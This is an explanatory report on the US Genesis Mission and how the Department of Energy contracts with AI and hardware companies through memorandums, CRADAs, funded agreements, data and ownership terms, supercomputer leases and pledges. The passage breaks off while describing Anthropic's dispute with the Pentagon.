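# The Genesis Mission as a model for government contracting with AI companies

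## What the Genesis Mission is and what the order commands

The Genesis Mission is a United States government programme that applies artificial intelligence (AI) to scientific research, energy and national security. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy (DOE) runs the programme using its own laboratories and supercomputers, along with computing time, AI models and expertise from private companies. These include frontier AI companies (developers of the most capable general AI models) such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

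A government that wants advanced AI for national purposes can take over the companies that build it or make agreements with them. A takeover would give the government the models, the people who make them and the decision about what to build next, while an agreement gives it only what the company consents to supply. The US government chose agreements for the Genesis Mission, under an order that invokes the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

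### The department and its laboratories

Besides its work on energy, DOE funds basic research in physics and other sciences, and one of its agencies, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Much of this work happens at 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley.

At nearly all of the laboratories, the government owns the site and the equipment, while an outside contractor employs the staff and manages the work. The Department of Energy (DOE) sets the laboratory's mission, pays its costs and can choose another contractor when the contract ends. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley on these terms, and a subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which federal employees run. In *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform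 American Science and Innovation* (2025), DOE promised the Genesis Mission the expertise of "roughly 40,000 DOE scientists, engineers, and technical staff", most of whom work for contractors.

DOE has long paid private organisations to do public science, but that experience only partly applies to AI companies. A laboratory contractor works in a government building, on government machines, and usually has no other customer at that site. A frontier AI company controls its own models, decides who may use them, and earns most of its money from other customers.

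### What the order requires

Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It describes the wartime project as a basis for the founding of DOE and its laboratories. The order compares the two efforts only in urgency and ambition, and it does not reproduce the Manhattan Project's chain of command.

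Most of the practical instructions concern one thing that DOE must build and operate, the American Science and Security Platform. The order lists its parts:

- high-performance computing, both on the laboratories' supercomputers and in secure cloud systems;
- software for AI modelling and analysis, including agents (AI programs that carry out tasks of many steps) to explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine work;
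- predictive models, simulations and tools for improving designs;
- foundation models, which are large models that serve many uses, for particular scientific fields;
- secure access to datasets, whether federal, open, proprietary or synthetic;
- tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI directs or assists.

The parts are meant to work as a loop. Federal research data, which the order calls the world's largest collection of its kind, would train the scientific models. AI agents would use those models to propose and test hypotheses, first in simulation and then in automated laboratories, and the results would become new data.

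The order divides authority over the mission between the Energy Secretary and the president's science adviser, formally the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. The Secretary implements the mission within DOE, sets priorities there and operates the platform. The adviser provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. In practice the adviser can convene the agencies, but the Secretary has the laboratories and computers. The two offices have since described the arrangement differently, and the order supports either reading. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) called the mission "led by the White House" and said that it had only begun at DOE. Four months later, the Department of Energy's first-anniversary *FACT SHEET* (2026) said the department led the mission "in coordination with" the adviser.

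It also sets a timetable, which runs from the day of signing.

| Deadline | Date | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | The Secretary sends the science adviser a list of at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 30 days after the list | 22 February 2026 at the latest | The adviser reviews the list and coordinates an expanded one with other agencies |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | The Secretary identifies the computing, storage and networking available, including through industry partners |
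| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | The Secretary identifies a first set of data and models, and plans how to bring in datasets from other agencies, universities and companies |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | The Secretary reviews the laboratories' capacity for robotic, AI-directed experiments and manufacturing |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | The Secretary seeks to demonstrate an initial operating capability of the platform for at least one challenge |
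| One year, then annually | 24 November 2026 | The Secretary reports to the President |

DOE can fulfill all but one of these duties by producing documents. Only the 270-day deadline calls for a working system, and the Secretary only has to "seek to demonstrate" the capability, subject to available appropriations. The order sets no deadline for its instructions on partnerships with companies, which include standard agreements and policies on intellectual property.

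### What the order leaves out

The order sets no goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It tells DOE to provide AI models for scientific fields and agents for research, although its references to a race for dominance in AI and a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization" could suggest a wider ambition. In autumn 2026, DOE began to write "Super Intelligence (SI)" where it had written AI. Its anniversary fact sheet says the 2025 order was to harness Super Intelligence, but the order never uses that phrase. DOE uses it as a new name for AI, without implying AI beyond human ability.

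The order also gives no one the power to compel a company, and a company that declines to take part breaks no rule. It does not cite the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets a president require firms to put government orders first. Instead, DOE is to identify what is "available through industry partners", and agencies may use joint funding calls or prize competitions to attract private firms.

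The order tells DOE to impose conditions on outsiders who use federal data, models and computers. They must be vetted, meet cybersecurity standards, and comply with classification and export controls. The order contains no rules for the companies' own frontier models. It does not require a company that trains a model in its own data centre on its own data to run safety tests, report to the government or protect the model against theft.

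The order supplies no money. Its closing provisions make everything in it subject to the availability of appropriations, which only Congress can make. A year later, Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that a shortage of money was keeping the mission from having the impact it should. Congress had not yet passed a budget for fiscal year 2027. Any later president can also revoke the order, while Gil describes Genesis as a decade's work that Congress needs to adopt as its own. Senators Mike Lee and Mark Warner discussed writing the programme into law at a DOE summit in July 2026, according to *Inside the Genesis Mission Summit*, an account by Apadula, the head of a funding consultancy.

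The order therefore consists mainly of instructions from the President to his own officials. Any obligations a company has to the mission come from agreements it has signed.

### The first year

On the day of the order, Energy Secretary Chris Wright put Gil in charge, and Gil was still director a year later. He had come to government from IBM, where he was a senior vice president in its research arm.

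The clearest sign of growth is the list of challenges, which sets what the platform is for. The order called for at least 20. In February 2026 DOE published 26, as Nuclear News reported in *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). By the anniversary DOE counted 33, and Apadula dates the increase to the July summit. The White House named 18 challenges that month and called them new, but because the list grew by only seven, most of the 18 must have continued or replaced earlier entries.

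The July challenges also extend beyond energy. In one, the Department of Health and Human Services would combine its long-running health studies with the Environmental Protection Agency's data on chemicals, and use DOE's computers to look for the causes of chronic disease. In another, DOE and NASA would analyse more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. Others are military. The Department of War and NNSA intend to use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapon components, including nuclear ones. A company that supplies a general model to the platform may therefore support both cancer research and weapons work through the same programme, so the terms of its agreement matter.

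Counts of the participating agencies vary. The White House said more than 15 in July, Wilkinson said around 15 in November, and DOE said 20 that same week. DOE's count of research projects is firmer, at 297 across 369 institutions by October, after a call for proposals in March drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. One project, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, aims to simulate up to a billion electricity-grid scenarios in 24 hours. Most of the projects are too new to have produced results.

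The mission's headline aim, to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, comes from DOE's launch announcement, published the same day as the order. The order itself promises only to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment" in research. The announcement gives neither a measure of productivity nor a starting value. In the White House's July version, the aim is to double research "output", which could happen because spending doubles, with productivity unchanged. Unless DOE settles on a definition, nobody will be able to tell in 2035 whether the mission succeeded.

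### Whether the platform met its deadline

DOE's American Science Cloud, the platform's layer for open science, launched in October 2025, a month before the order, according to Berkeley Lab. The cloud links data, models and computers across the laboratories. In February 2026 Gil told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that a minimum viable product of the platform would come later that year.

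On 24 June, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that it described as "the first tangible demonstration of the platform". Engineers at the weapons laboratories designed it with AI and two NNSA supercomputers, made it by additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and in May dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over a proving ground in Utah. NNSA said development was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. The flights tested real hardware, but they are weaker evidence about the platform, because the announcement describes NNSA's own sites using NNSA's own computers, while the platform is meant to connect resources across many institutions. It is also unclear how much of the saving came from AI and how much from the printing.

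The Energy Department presented the platform on 22 July at the summit in Washington, 30 days before the deadline. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), the audience saw a recorded video after several delays and false starts, and some were disappointed that it was not live. The video showed a single sign-on that lets people from laboratories, universities and companies log in with their home institution's credentials. It also showed a Model Access Gateway, where a researcher picks an AI model, generates an access key and starts work, with "no waiting on procurement". The platform also offered simulation agents, laboratory datasets and a way for users to connect their own tools. The gateway matters most for relations with the companies, because it lets a scientist use a commercial model without buying anything from the company that made it.

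Access remained narrow after the summit. DOE said the 278 research teams it had just selected would be able to use the platform. The American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* limits accounts to teams that have first-phase awards and DOE approval to access the gateway.

DOE probably met the deadline under the order's lenient wording, because it sought to demonstrate a capability and showed one a month early. Whether it did so on a stricter reading is unclear. "Initial operating capability" normally means that a first group of users can do real work on a system, and the order tied it to at least one named challenge. A recorded video does not establish that, and DOE appears never to have publicly declared that the platform had reached the milestone. The director of Savannah River National Laboratory told FedScoop at the summit that his laboratory looked forward to using the platform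 "as it emerges", which suggests it was still being built.

The Secretary's first annual report was due on 24 November 2026. DOE published its anniversary fact sheet that day, but no public copy of the report seems to exist. The order does not require the report to be published, only that it go to the President through the science adviser and the budget director. The report must cover, among other subjects, the scope and outcomes of the partnerships with private companies, including any technology that has passed into commercial use. For now, people outside the government can judge those partnerships only from press releases and whichever agreements have become public.

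## The agreements, from a memorandum to a paid award

Section 5(c) of the order gives instructions on standard partnership agreements, intellectual property and security, and names cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) as one type of agreement to use. DOE has since offered companies several kinds of agreement, from a statement of interest to a funded project with detailed ownership terms. The frontier AI companies joined the mission through the least binding kind.

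### Memorandums of understanding

On 18 December 2025 DOE announced that 24 organisations had signed memorandums of understanding (MOUs), which are written statements of intent to cooperate. Each had either answered a DOE request for information or already had relevant projects with the department and its laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025).

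| Main business | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| Cloud computing and data centres | Amazon Web Services, Armada, CoreWeave, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Chips, servers and supercomputers | AMD, Cerebras, Dell, Groq, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Intel, NVIDIA |
| AI for science and engineering | Periodic Labs, Project Prometheus, Radical AI |
| Software and consulting | Accenture, Palantir |
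| Prizes and data competitions | DrivenData, XPRIZE |

The groups overlap, since Google also runs a cloud business and designs chips, and Microsoft and IBM build AI models.

Unlike a contract for services, an MOU is normally a promise to explore working together, and neither party can sue the other if nothing comes of it. None of the signed texts appears to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether these MOUs follow the usual pattern. The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called them "24 new research partnerships", but the announcement's opening sentence describes the signatories as "interested in collaborating", which is probably closer to what they agreed. The one condition DOE mentioned is that products made for the mission will be "architecture-agnostic", which presumably means they should not depend on one manufacturer's hardware.

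More organisations joined over the following months. Siemens signed an MOU in March 2026. According to Washington Technology's *Siemens joins Genesis Mission* (2026), the company plans to support AI workflows in specialised fields, whereas OpenAI and xAI offer models. By June the Department of Energy listed 66 partner organisations on its website, including mining companies, electric utilities and aerospace manufacturers. The list included all 24 original signatories except Anthropic, and the department gave no reason there for the omission. Without the text of Anthropic's MOU, outsiders cannot tell whether it is still in force or what either side would have to do to end it.

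### The consortium and CRADAs

In February 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) launched the Genesis Mission Consortium, a membership body for companies, universities and laboratories. TechWerx, run by the research institute RTI International, administers it as a partnership intermediary, an outside organisation that helps a federal agency find partners and arrange agreements with them. DOE's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists the consortium's tasks as matching members for funding calls, publicising DOE's solicitations, executing agreements and tracking the results. Members can also join working groups on AI models, data standards, computing and robotics.

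The announcement doesn't mention any requirement for members to contribute computing time, models or money, so membership seems to give a company contacts and news of funding without committing it to supply anything. The consortium matters more for DOE, because an outside organisation now does some of the work of reaching agreements.

A company that wants to do research with a federal laboratory needs a binding agreement, usually a CRADA, in which the two sides divide up the work and settle in advance who will own the results. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it cannot pay the company. The company gets an option on an exclusive licence, within an agreed field, to inventions by the laboratory's staff. The laboratory can keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. The company must do its share of one project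 and respect the terms on confidentiality and ownership, but the laboratory gains no general claim on the company's models.

### The funded agreement

DOE pays for research through a request for applications that it opened in March 2026. Winners outside the laboratories sign an other transaction (OT) agreement, a binding federal agreement that is not a procurement contract, grant, cooperative agreement or loan. DOE published its standard terms on 2 July 2026 in *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). These terms bind award winners and, where a winner must pass clauses on, its subcontractors. An MOU signatory that has not won an award or joined a winning team has no obligations to DOE under them.

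To complete the sample agreement, DOE and the winner choose between two payment versions, two patent appendices and two data appendices, then negotiate the list of work. The agreement's stated purpose includes the "development and deployment of self-improving AI models", a phrase its definitions don't cover.

DOE relies on 42 U.S.C. 7256, a section of the act that established the department, for legal authority. Most of the standard procurement and grant rules do not apply, so the signed agreement must set the remaining terms. Civil rights and environmental laws still apply, and federal auditors can examine the project's records.

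In the milestone version, DOE pays a fixed sum after it accepts each deliverable. The team must sign its internal agreements, prepare its data, build a model and close out the project, in that order. The model must be available to scientists on the American Science Cloud. DOE has ten business days to accept or reject a deliverable, and can end the agreement if the team misses a deadline. The reimbursement version covers actual costs. Despite its name, it pays in advance, and the recipient draws the money as close as possible to the day it spends it. The choice of version determines who bears the risk of failure. A company that spends its budget without producing a working model loses the milestone payment under the first version, but under the second it can generally keep the money that covered its allowable costs.

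DOE holds a go/no-go review after six months. Either side can also leave without cause on 30 days' written notice. If DOE leaves, its agreements officer decides how much to pay for unfinished work. DOE's liability for ending the agreement cannot exceed the payment for the current milestone or, in the reimbursement version, the federal share of the project. Neither party owes the other lost profits. These terms protect the department's budget, but they also let an AI company withdraw its staff on 30 days' notice, even if a research team has come to depend on them.

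DOE has limited power to direct the work while it is under way. Its technical representative cannot order anything outside the agreed scope, and both parties must sign any change to the milestones. The dispute process favours the department, because the last appeal goes to DOE's own senior procurement executive.

The rules on foreign participation are stricter. Foreign entities need a waiver to take part, but a foreign company's American subsidiary does not count as foreign if it is organised to do business in the United States. DOE bars awardees owned or controlled by China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or Belarus, and can add countries to that list on its own authority. Awardees cannot appeal DOE's security decisions. All work must take place in the United States unless DOE grants a written waiver, but teams may buy equipment abroad.

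The agreement covers "unclassified, publicly releasable research", and awardees get no access to classified information. An awardee that produces something it thinks should be secret must submit it for review and restrict access. If DOE does not respond within 30 days, or 90 days for information about nuclear material or nuclear energy, the restriction lapses. At least the classified parts of the mission's weapons challenges must therefore run under other agreements, and DOE has published no equivalent terms for those.

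### Who owns a model trained on laboratory data

A winning team also needs an agreement among its own members. DOE offers a template data use agreement for teams that include a laboratory. Its basic rule is that each party owns what it develops alone, and the parties jointly own what they develop together. A laboratory therefore does not gain ownership of a model merely by supplying data it already had.

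Fine-tuning complicates this. It means training an existing general model further on specialised data, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Suppose a laboratory and an AI company adapt the company's model using the laboratory's records of fusion experiments. The template offers three ways to assign the result:

- whoever developed the new weights owns them, subject to the licence on the original model;
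- both parties own the new weights jointly;
- the laboratory owns the architecture and training code, the company owns the task-specific weights, and each licenses the other for the project and for government purposes.

In each case the company keeps its original model and licenses it only for the project, so the laboratory needs a separate licence to use it afterwards. Because a fine-tuned model contains or depends on the original weights, the laboratory could own the new version and still need the company's permission to run it.

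The laboratory's existing data is likewise licensed only for the project, so the company may not use it to train its next commercial model. Any cloud service the team uses must prevent the provider from training on or retaining the data. The company may, however, use the project's own models and datasets in its internal, non-commercial research.

The government keeps a free and irrevocable licence to copy, adapt and distribute copyrightable work from the project, but for up to five years it must respect any confidentiality marking. The parties also choose who will deploy the finished model. If the company deploys it, DOE and the laboratory may use the model but cannot distribute its unpublished parts outside the government for two years, except to contractors under a non-disclosure agreement. If the laboratory deploys it, the company faces similar limits with no end date.

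A company and a laboratory sign a second form, the AI Bridge agreement, to authorise their joint work. It cites the CRADA statute and is in effect a short CRADA for Genesis projects. The two sides exchange no money, because DOE pays the laboratory directly. One version of the form requires the data use agreement. The other version bars the parties from exchanging proprietary information and requires them to release their data and model, including source code and weights, under an open-source licence. A company that keeps its weights secret could hardly fine-tune its main model on those terms.

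The OT agreement's appendices define the government's rights against the award winner. Both patent options let the winner keep title to its inventions and give the government a free licence, which extends to use on the American Science Cloud. Both also require the winner to manufacture resulting products substantially in the United States, unless it can show DOE that this is not commercially feasible. A winner that breaks this rule can lose its patents without compensation. The "simplified" option mainly shortens the procedure, but it also drops a clause that lets the winner keep a licence when the government takes title for reasons other than a breach of the manufacturing rule.

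The data options differ more. The open one gives the government unlimited rights in everything the winner delivers. The proprietary one lets the winner protect its prepared data and models for a period that DOE sets. In return, for two years after the project ends, the winner must get DOE's approval before giving unpublished data or intellectual property to a foreign-owned entity. Open-source releases are exempt, so a winner could publish its model's weights for anyone to download but would need permission to license them privately to a British company.

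The data use agreement also contains safety rules, which the executive order did not impose on companies' own models. Before releasing a model that could help someone design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, the parties must try to provoke harmful behaviour from it and assess its safety. They must also keep training logs and report security incidents to each other. These duties cover the project's models and data, but do not appear to cover the general model a company brings to the project unless the team releases a version of it.

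### What an award looks like

Siemens Energy, a separate company from Siemens, has an award for an electricity grid project. The budget is $469,000, of which $120,000 goes to the company and $250,000 to Los Alamos, leaving $99,000 for other costs or partners. DOE would pay Los Alamos its share directly under the standard bridge agreement. Siemens Energy was not on DOE's list of partners in June, so a company does not seem to need an MOU to win an award.

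This company's parent is German, so if its American arm accepted the proprietary data option, the arm would probably need DOE's approval under the ownership terms to share unpublished project data with the parent for two years after the project ended.

The Siemens Energy award is slightly below the published range. AAU, an association of research universities, cites a report in *Science* that all but one of the first winners would receive Phase I funding of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months' work. Teams that succeed can compete for Phase II, which pays $6 million to $15 million over three years. Brookhaven National Laboratory announced a $14.2 million Phase II project, about 30 times the size of the Siemens Energy award, in *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*. In October DOE added 12 Phase II awards totalling $159 million, or about $13 million each, according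 to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private fusion company, leads one of them.

Companies lead only 19 of the 278 projects in the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), while universities lead 168, national laboratories 87 and nonprofits four. Yet companies make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions, so most of them have joined teams that other organisations lead. Their duties therefore come from the team's internal agreement and the terms the leader passes on. The department also warned that selection did not commit it to fund anyone, and that it could cancel negotiations for any reason.

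A $750,000 award may matter to a start-up, but it gives DOE little leverage over how a frontier AI company develops its models.

### Speed and its costs

Energy Secretary Chris Wright has used the phrase "business deal" when arguing for speed, and DOE has moved quickly by government standards. It opened the call in March, posted the sample agreement on 2 July and named the first winners on 22 July. Standard forms help it move faster. Los Alamos National Laboratory is taking part in 19 projects led by other institutions, and without a common template its lawyers might have had to negotiate each one from scratch.

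But the sample shows signs of haste. Milestone 3 requires the team to build its model from data prepared in "Milestone 3", the same milestone. In the proprietary data appendix, the clause that gives the government unlimited rights makes an exception for data with a protective notice, but refers to the wrong notice. Lawyers can correct both errors during negotiation, but if they miss the second, it could lead to a dispute over who may publish a model.

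Competition for the research awards was strong, but DOE has not described a comparable contest for the MOUs. A company that helps shape the platform early could have an advantage when DOE later decides whose models and chips to use. The partner list has since grown to 66, which makes favouritism towards the first 24 less likely, but DOE has not explained how it chooses the models it offers to researchers.

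Flexible agreements also need capable negotiators. For each project, officials may have to settle the payment method, the patent and data terms and the period of confidentiality, while the laboratories bargain over who owns the weights. A large AI company can bring specialist lawyers to those talks, while DOE's agreements officers have hundreds of projects to handle. The sample lets the department use non-federal staff to administer and oversee those projects. Matching the agreement to the job would help. A CRADA suits joint research in which the company needs no federal money, and an OT agreement suits paid research with an uncertain result. An ordinary procurement contract suits a finished service, such as access to a commercial model, because it has established rules on competition and price.

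The Department of Energy made its research awards fairly easy to examine by publishing the sample, although winners may redact commercially sensitive parts of their team agreements even in the copies they send to the department. The supply of frontier models is harder to examine. The department promised the July teams AI models "made available through industry partners" but has not published the terms of supply. Outsiders therefore do not know whether a company can withdraw a model midway through a project, restrict its use in weapons research, or start charging for it once scientists depend on it.

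## Who supplies the computers, the models and the money

Companies supply the Genesis Mission with computing time, access to their models and staff who know how to use both. DOE supplies research data, scientists, sites with electricity and cooling, and the prospect of future sales. Each side would struggle to replace what the other supplies. AI specialists are scarce in the federal workforce and earn far more in industry, according to *The Genesis Mission*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The companies cannot recreate the laboratories' decades of experimental records. Many of those records are not ready for use, and Gil told Wilkinson in November 2026 that preparing them for AI would still take "a huge amount of effort".

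### The four supercomputers

DOE's laboratories have bought supercomputers from private manufacturers for decades. The recent deals differ from those purchases mainly in who pays for the machine and who keeps it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a technology conference in May 2026 that the government would neither design nor build "the new biggest machines", according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026).

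The Department of Energy announced four computers in late October 2025, about a month before the executive order. AMD is the main partner for Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. NVIDIA and Oracle are the partners for Solstice and Equinox at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The order therefore did not bring about these deals, although the department now counts Lux among the mission's first-year milestones.

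The terms are clearest for Lux. Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at Oak Ridge, told GovCIO Media that the laboratory was leasing the machine. Oak Ridge operates Lux and provides the data, space, power and cooling. Under a lease, the laboratory avoids a large purchase, and the owner normally bears the risk that the chips will lose value as newer ones appear. However, the laboratory may have to give back the machine after paying to use it.

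Lux also came online quickly, in less than a year. A leading laboratory supercomputer normally takes several years from the call for bids to first use, and Oak Ridge does not expect delivery of Discovery until 2028.

The companies also get computing time in return for what they supply. When DOE announced the AMD deal, a department official told Reuters that the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and that both sides would share the computing power. The laboratory has obtained a supercomputer on unusually good terms if the companies' share is small, but if it is large, Oak Ridge is housing and powering what is partly a commercial machine.

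At Argonne, NVIDIA plans to put 100,000 of its Blackwell chips into Solstice and 10,000 into Equinox. Ian Buck, who runs NVIDIA's supercomputing business, told the May conference that Argonne would get the same technology the major AI companies use, and that it would be there "for all of the scientists". He did not say who will own the machines or whether NVIDIA and Oracle will keep some of the computing time for other customers. Tourassi described a lease only for Lux, so the other three machines may have different terms.

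### What the AI companies offered

Google made the most specific offer of the three best-known AI developers. In December 2025 its AI division, Google DeepMind, promised scientists at all 17 national laboratories faster access to its scientific models and agents, starting with AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses. OpenAI described its agreement as continuing work in which it had "already deployed frontier models in real research environments". Anthropic spoke more generally about combining its models with DOE's scientific assets, according to PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*.

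Some of the cooperation began before the mission. Amazon Web Services was already working with Idaho National Laboratory on AI tools to cut costs and shorten development, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. Anthropic had spent more than a year working with NNSA, DOE's nuclear weapons agency, on ways to use its model Claude safely in top-secret settings. That work produced a classifier, a program that flags conversations in which someone may be seeking dangerous nuclear knowledge. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in testing and that Anthropic had begun running it on a small part of Claude's traffic. In this case the government's expertise improved a company's product, so the laboratories are not the only ones to benefit from these partnerships.

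In October 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium. NVIDIA pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Eight other companies, including Anthropic and Google, pledged the remaining $700 million.

Lux, the classifier and OpenAI's earlier deployments are the best-documented deliveries so far. The newer pledges are harder to judge because DOE's totals include what companies have committed, including any credits that scientists have not used.

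### The money

The headline sums differ in kind, and some overlap.

| Announced | Sum | From | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | DOE, for early work on the platform | Cash, mostly from existing budgets |
| March 2026 | $293 million | DOE, for research teams | Cash, mostly from existing budgets |
| July 2026 | Over $800 million | Consortium members | Mostly in-kind, with some cash |
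| July 2026 | Over $5 billion | Federal agencies | Public money, probably from existing or requested budgets |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 11 technology companies | In-kind |
| October 2026 | $159 million | DOE, for 12 larger projects | Cash, probably from the March call |
| November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Companies in the consortium | In-kind |

The figures for the companies' commitments appear to be running totals. If the July and October commitments had been separate, they would have added up to at least $3.2 billion by November, but DOE reported $2.5 billion. The Department of Energy (2026) listed computing, credits, model access, expertise and "direct funding" among the July commitments but did not say how much was cash. By November it was describing the whole $2.5 billion as "SI tools and computing resources".

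The value of an in-kind contribution depends on the price used to count it. A company that gives away model access with a list price of $200 million spends much less than that, because running a model for one more user costs less than the company charges. The two chipmakers, NVIDIA and AMD, pledged $1.5 billion, more than 60% of the October total. Some of that amount may overlap with the supercomputer deals at Argonne and Oak Ridge.

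The government's $5 billion is just as hard to interpret. Agencies can commit only money that Congress has already given them or that they hope to receive, so much of the $5 billion is probably ordinary research spending under a new name. On the day of the announcement, the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). News coverage sometimes confused the sums. The summary at the top of *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) links the $5 billion to the 278 projects that DOE selected in July, but those projects came out of the $293 million call.

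DOE's own awards are the easiest to trace. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the first $320 million went largely to national laboratories, including $30 million to Argonne. Universities and laboratories lead most of the 12 larger projects that DOE funded in October 2026, including an MIT project on particle physics and a University of Washington project to design enzymes.

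Future funding is uncertain. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, and both chambers rejected the request. In November, Senate appropriators published a draft that would cap funding for Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million. That is 39% of the request, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the request was for a single office.

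According to Wilkinson, Congress had not passed a 2027 budget by 23 November, so DOE and its laboratories were still operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Gil said partnerships mattered because public money was limited. But company pledges can replace only part of what Congress withholds, because computing credits cannot be used to pay a graduate student or repair a particle accelerator.

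### Whether the mission subsidises AI companies

Soon after the launch, Teknium of Nous Research, a small AI developer, asked on X whether the mission was "just a subsidy for big labs". VentureBeat (2025) linked the question to the heavy losses of frontier AI companies, citing an estimate that OpenAI had lost about $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025. It also noted that the order does not guarantee the companies access to federal computers, subsidised prices or money for training their models.

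The cash awards since then do little to support the charge. DOE's $293 million funding call, split among hundreds of teams, would have covered about four days of OpenAI's estimated losses. Companies lead few of the projects, and the frontier AI companies have pledged far more in services than they appear to have received in research money.

Companies may also gain future customers. DOE required large teams applying to the March call to include a private partner and encouraged small teams to do the same, according to Wilkinson. These partnerships introduce companies to research groups that could later pay for their services. Free credits can have a similar effect, since a scientist who builds a year's work around one model has a reason to keep using it after the credits run out.

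Hardware companies have a more direct route to public money. Oak Ridge pays Lux's owner to lease the machine, and any company that shares the computing time also benefits from the laboratory's space and power. Whether that is a subsidy depends on the rent and on each side's share of the time. If Oak Ridge pays below-market rent, the government could be the main beneficiary.

Access to data could also be very valuable to AI developers. After the launch, a popular post on X claimed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already received petabytes of the laboratories' proprietary data. VentureBeat found no public document showing that the companies had blanket access. DOE's later template for research teams would bar a company from training a commercial model on a laboratory's existing data.

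So far, the mission looks more like a way for frontier AI companies to win customers than a source of money for training models. It could still give these companies an advantage over a small developer like Nous Research, which cannot afford to give away hundreds of millions of dollars in services.

### Whether it takes money from other research

CSIS expected the mission to shift money away from some research programmes and computing time away from some scientists, because the order relied on existing resources instead of new funding. What is known of the early awards fits the prediction about money. According to IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, most of the $320 million, and of the March call, came from DOE's regular appropriations or from funds that laboratories set aside for research of their own choosing. Some came from the large tax and spending law that Congress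 passed in 2025.

Scientists are most concerned about the Office of Science, which pays for most of DOE's basic research. After changes at the department in late 2025, observers told the science journalist Adrian Cho that the office could shrink and become a home for "misfit research". One, who asked to remain anonymous, warned that DOE "can't abandon the rest of science".

The most specific allegation comes from Almeida (2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software. It reported that programme budgets for nuclear physicists at the laboratories would fall by about a third in fiscal year 2026, and that DOE was moving the money to Genesis even though Congress had kept the Office of Science's budget roughly steady. A vendor's blog is weak evidence for a cut of that size, so the figure needs confirmation from DOE's budget records.

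In a November 2026 interview, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as diversion. IFP notes that the funding includes projects that the Office of Science was already supporting. Putting the Genesis name on an existing AI project takes nothing from other researchers, but ending a physics grant to pay for a new AI model does. The $320 million is about 4% of the Office of Science's $8.2 billion annual budget, so the office as a whole could absorb it, but the loss would be severe if most of it came from one field.

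If Gil means that Genesis has taken no money from other research, his denial is hard to reconcile with the funding sources. Money from a regular budget that isn't growing has to be taken from some other use, unless it pays for work that was already under way. How much other research has lost is still unclear, but comparing each programme's spending before and after the launch would largely answer that.

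### Dependence on suppliers and the Anthropic dispute

The third objection is that laboratories will come to rely on models and machines that someone else controls. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested this within three months of the company joining the mission, though the government, rather than the company, cut off the supply.

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic accepted most of this but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. The supply-chain risk label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage government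 systems.

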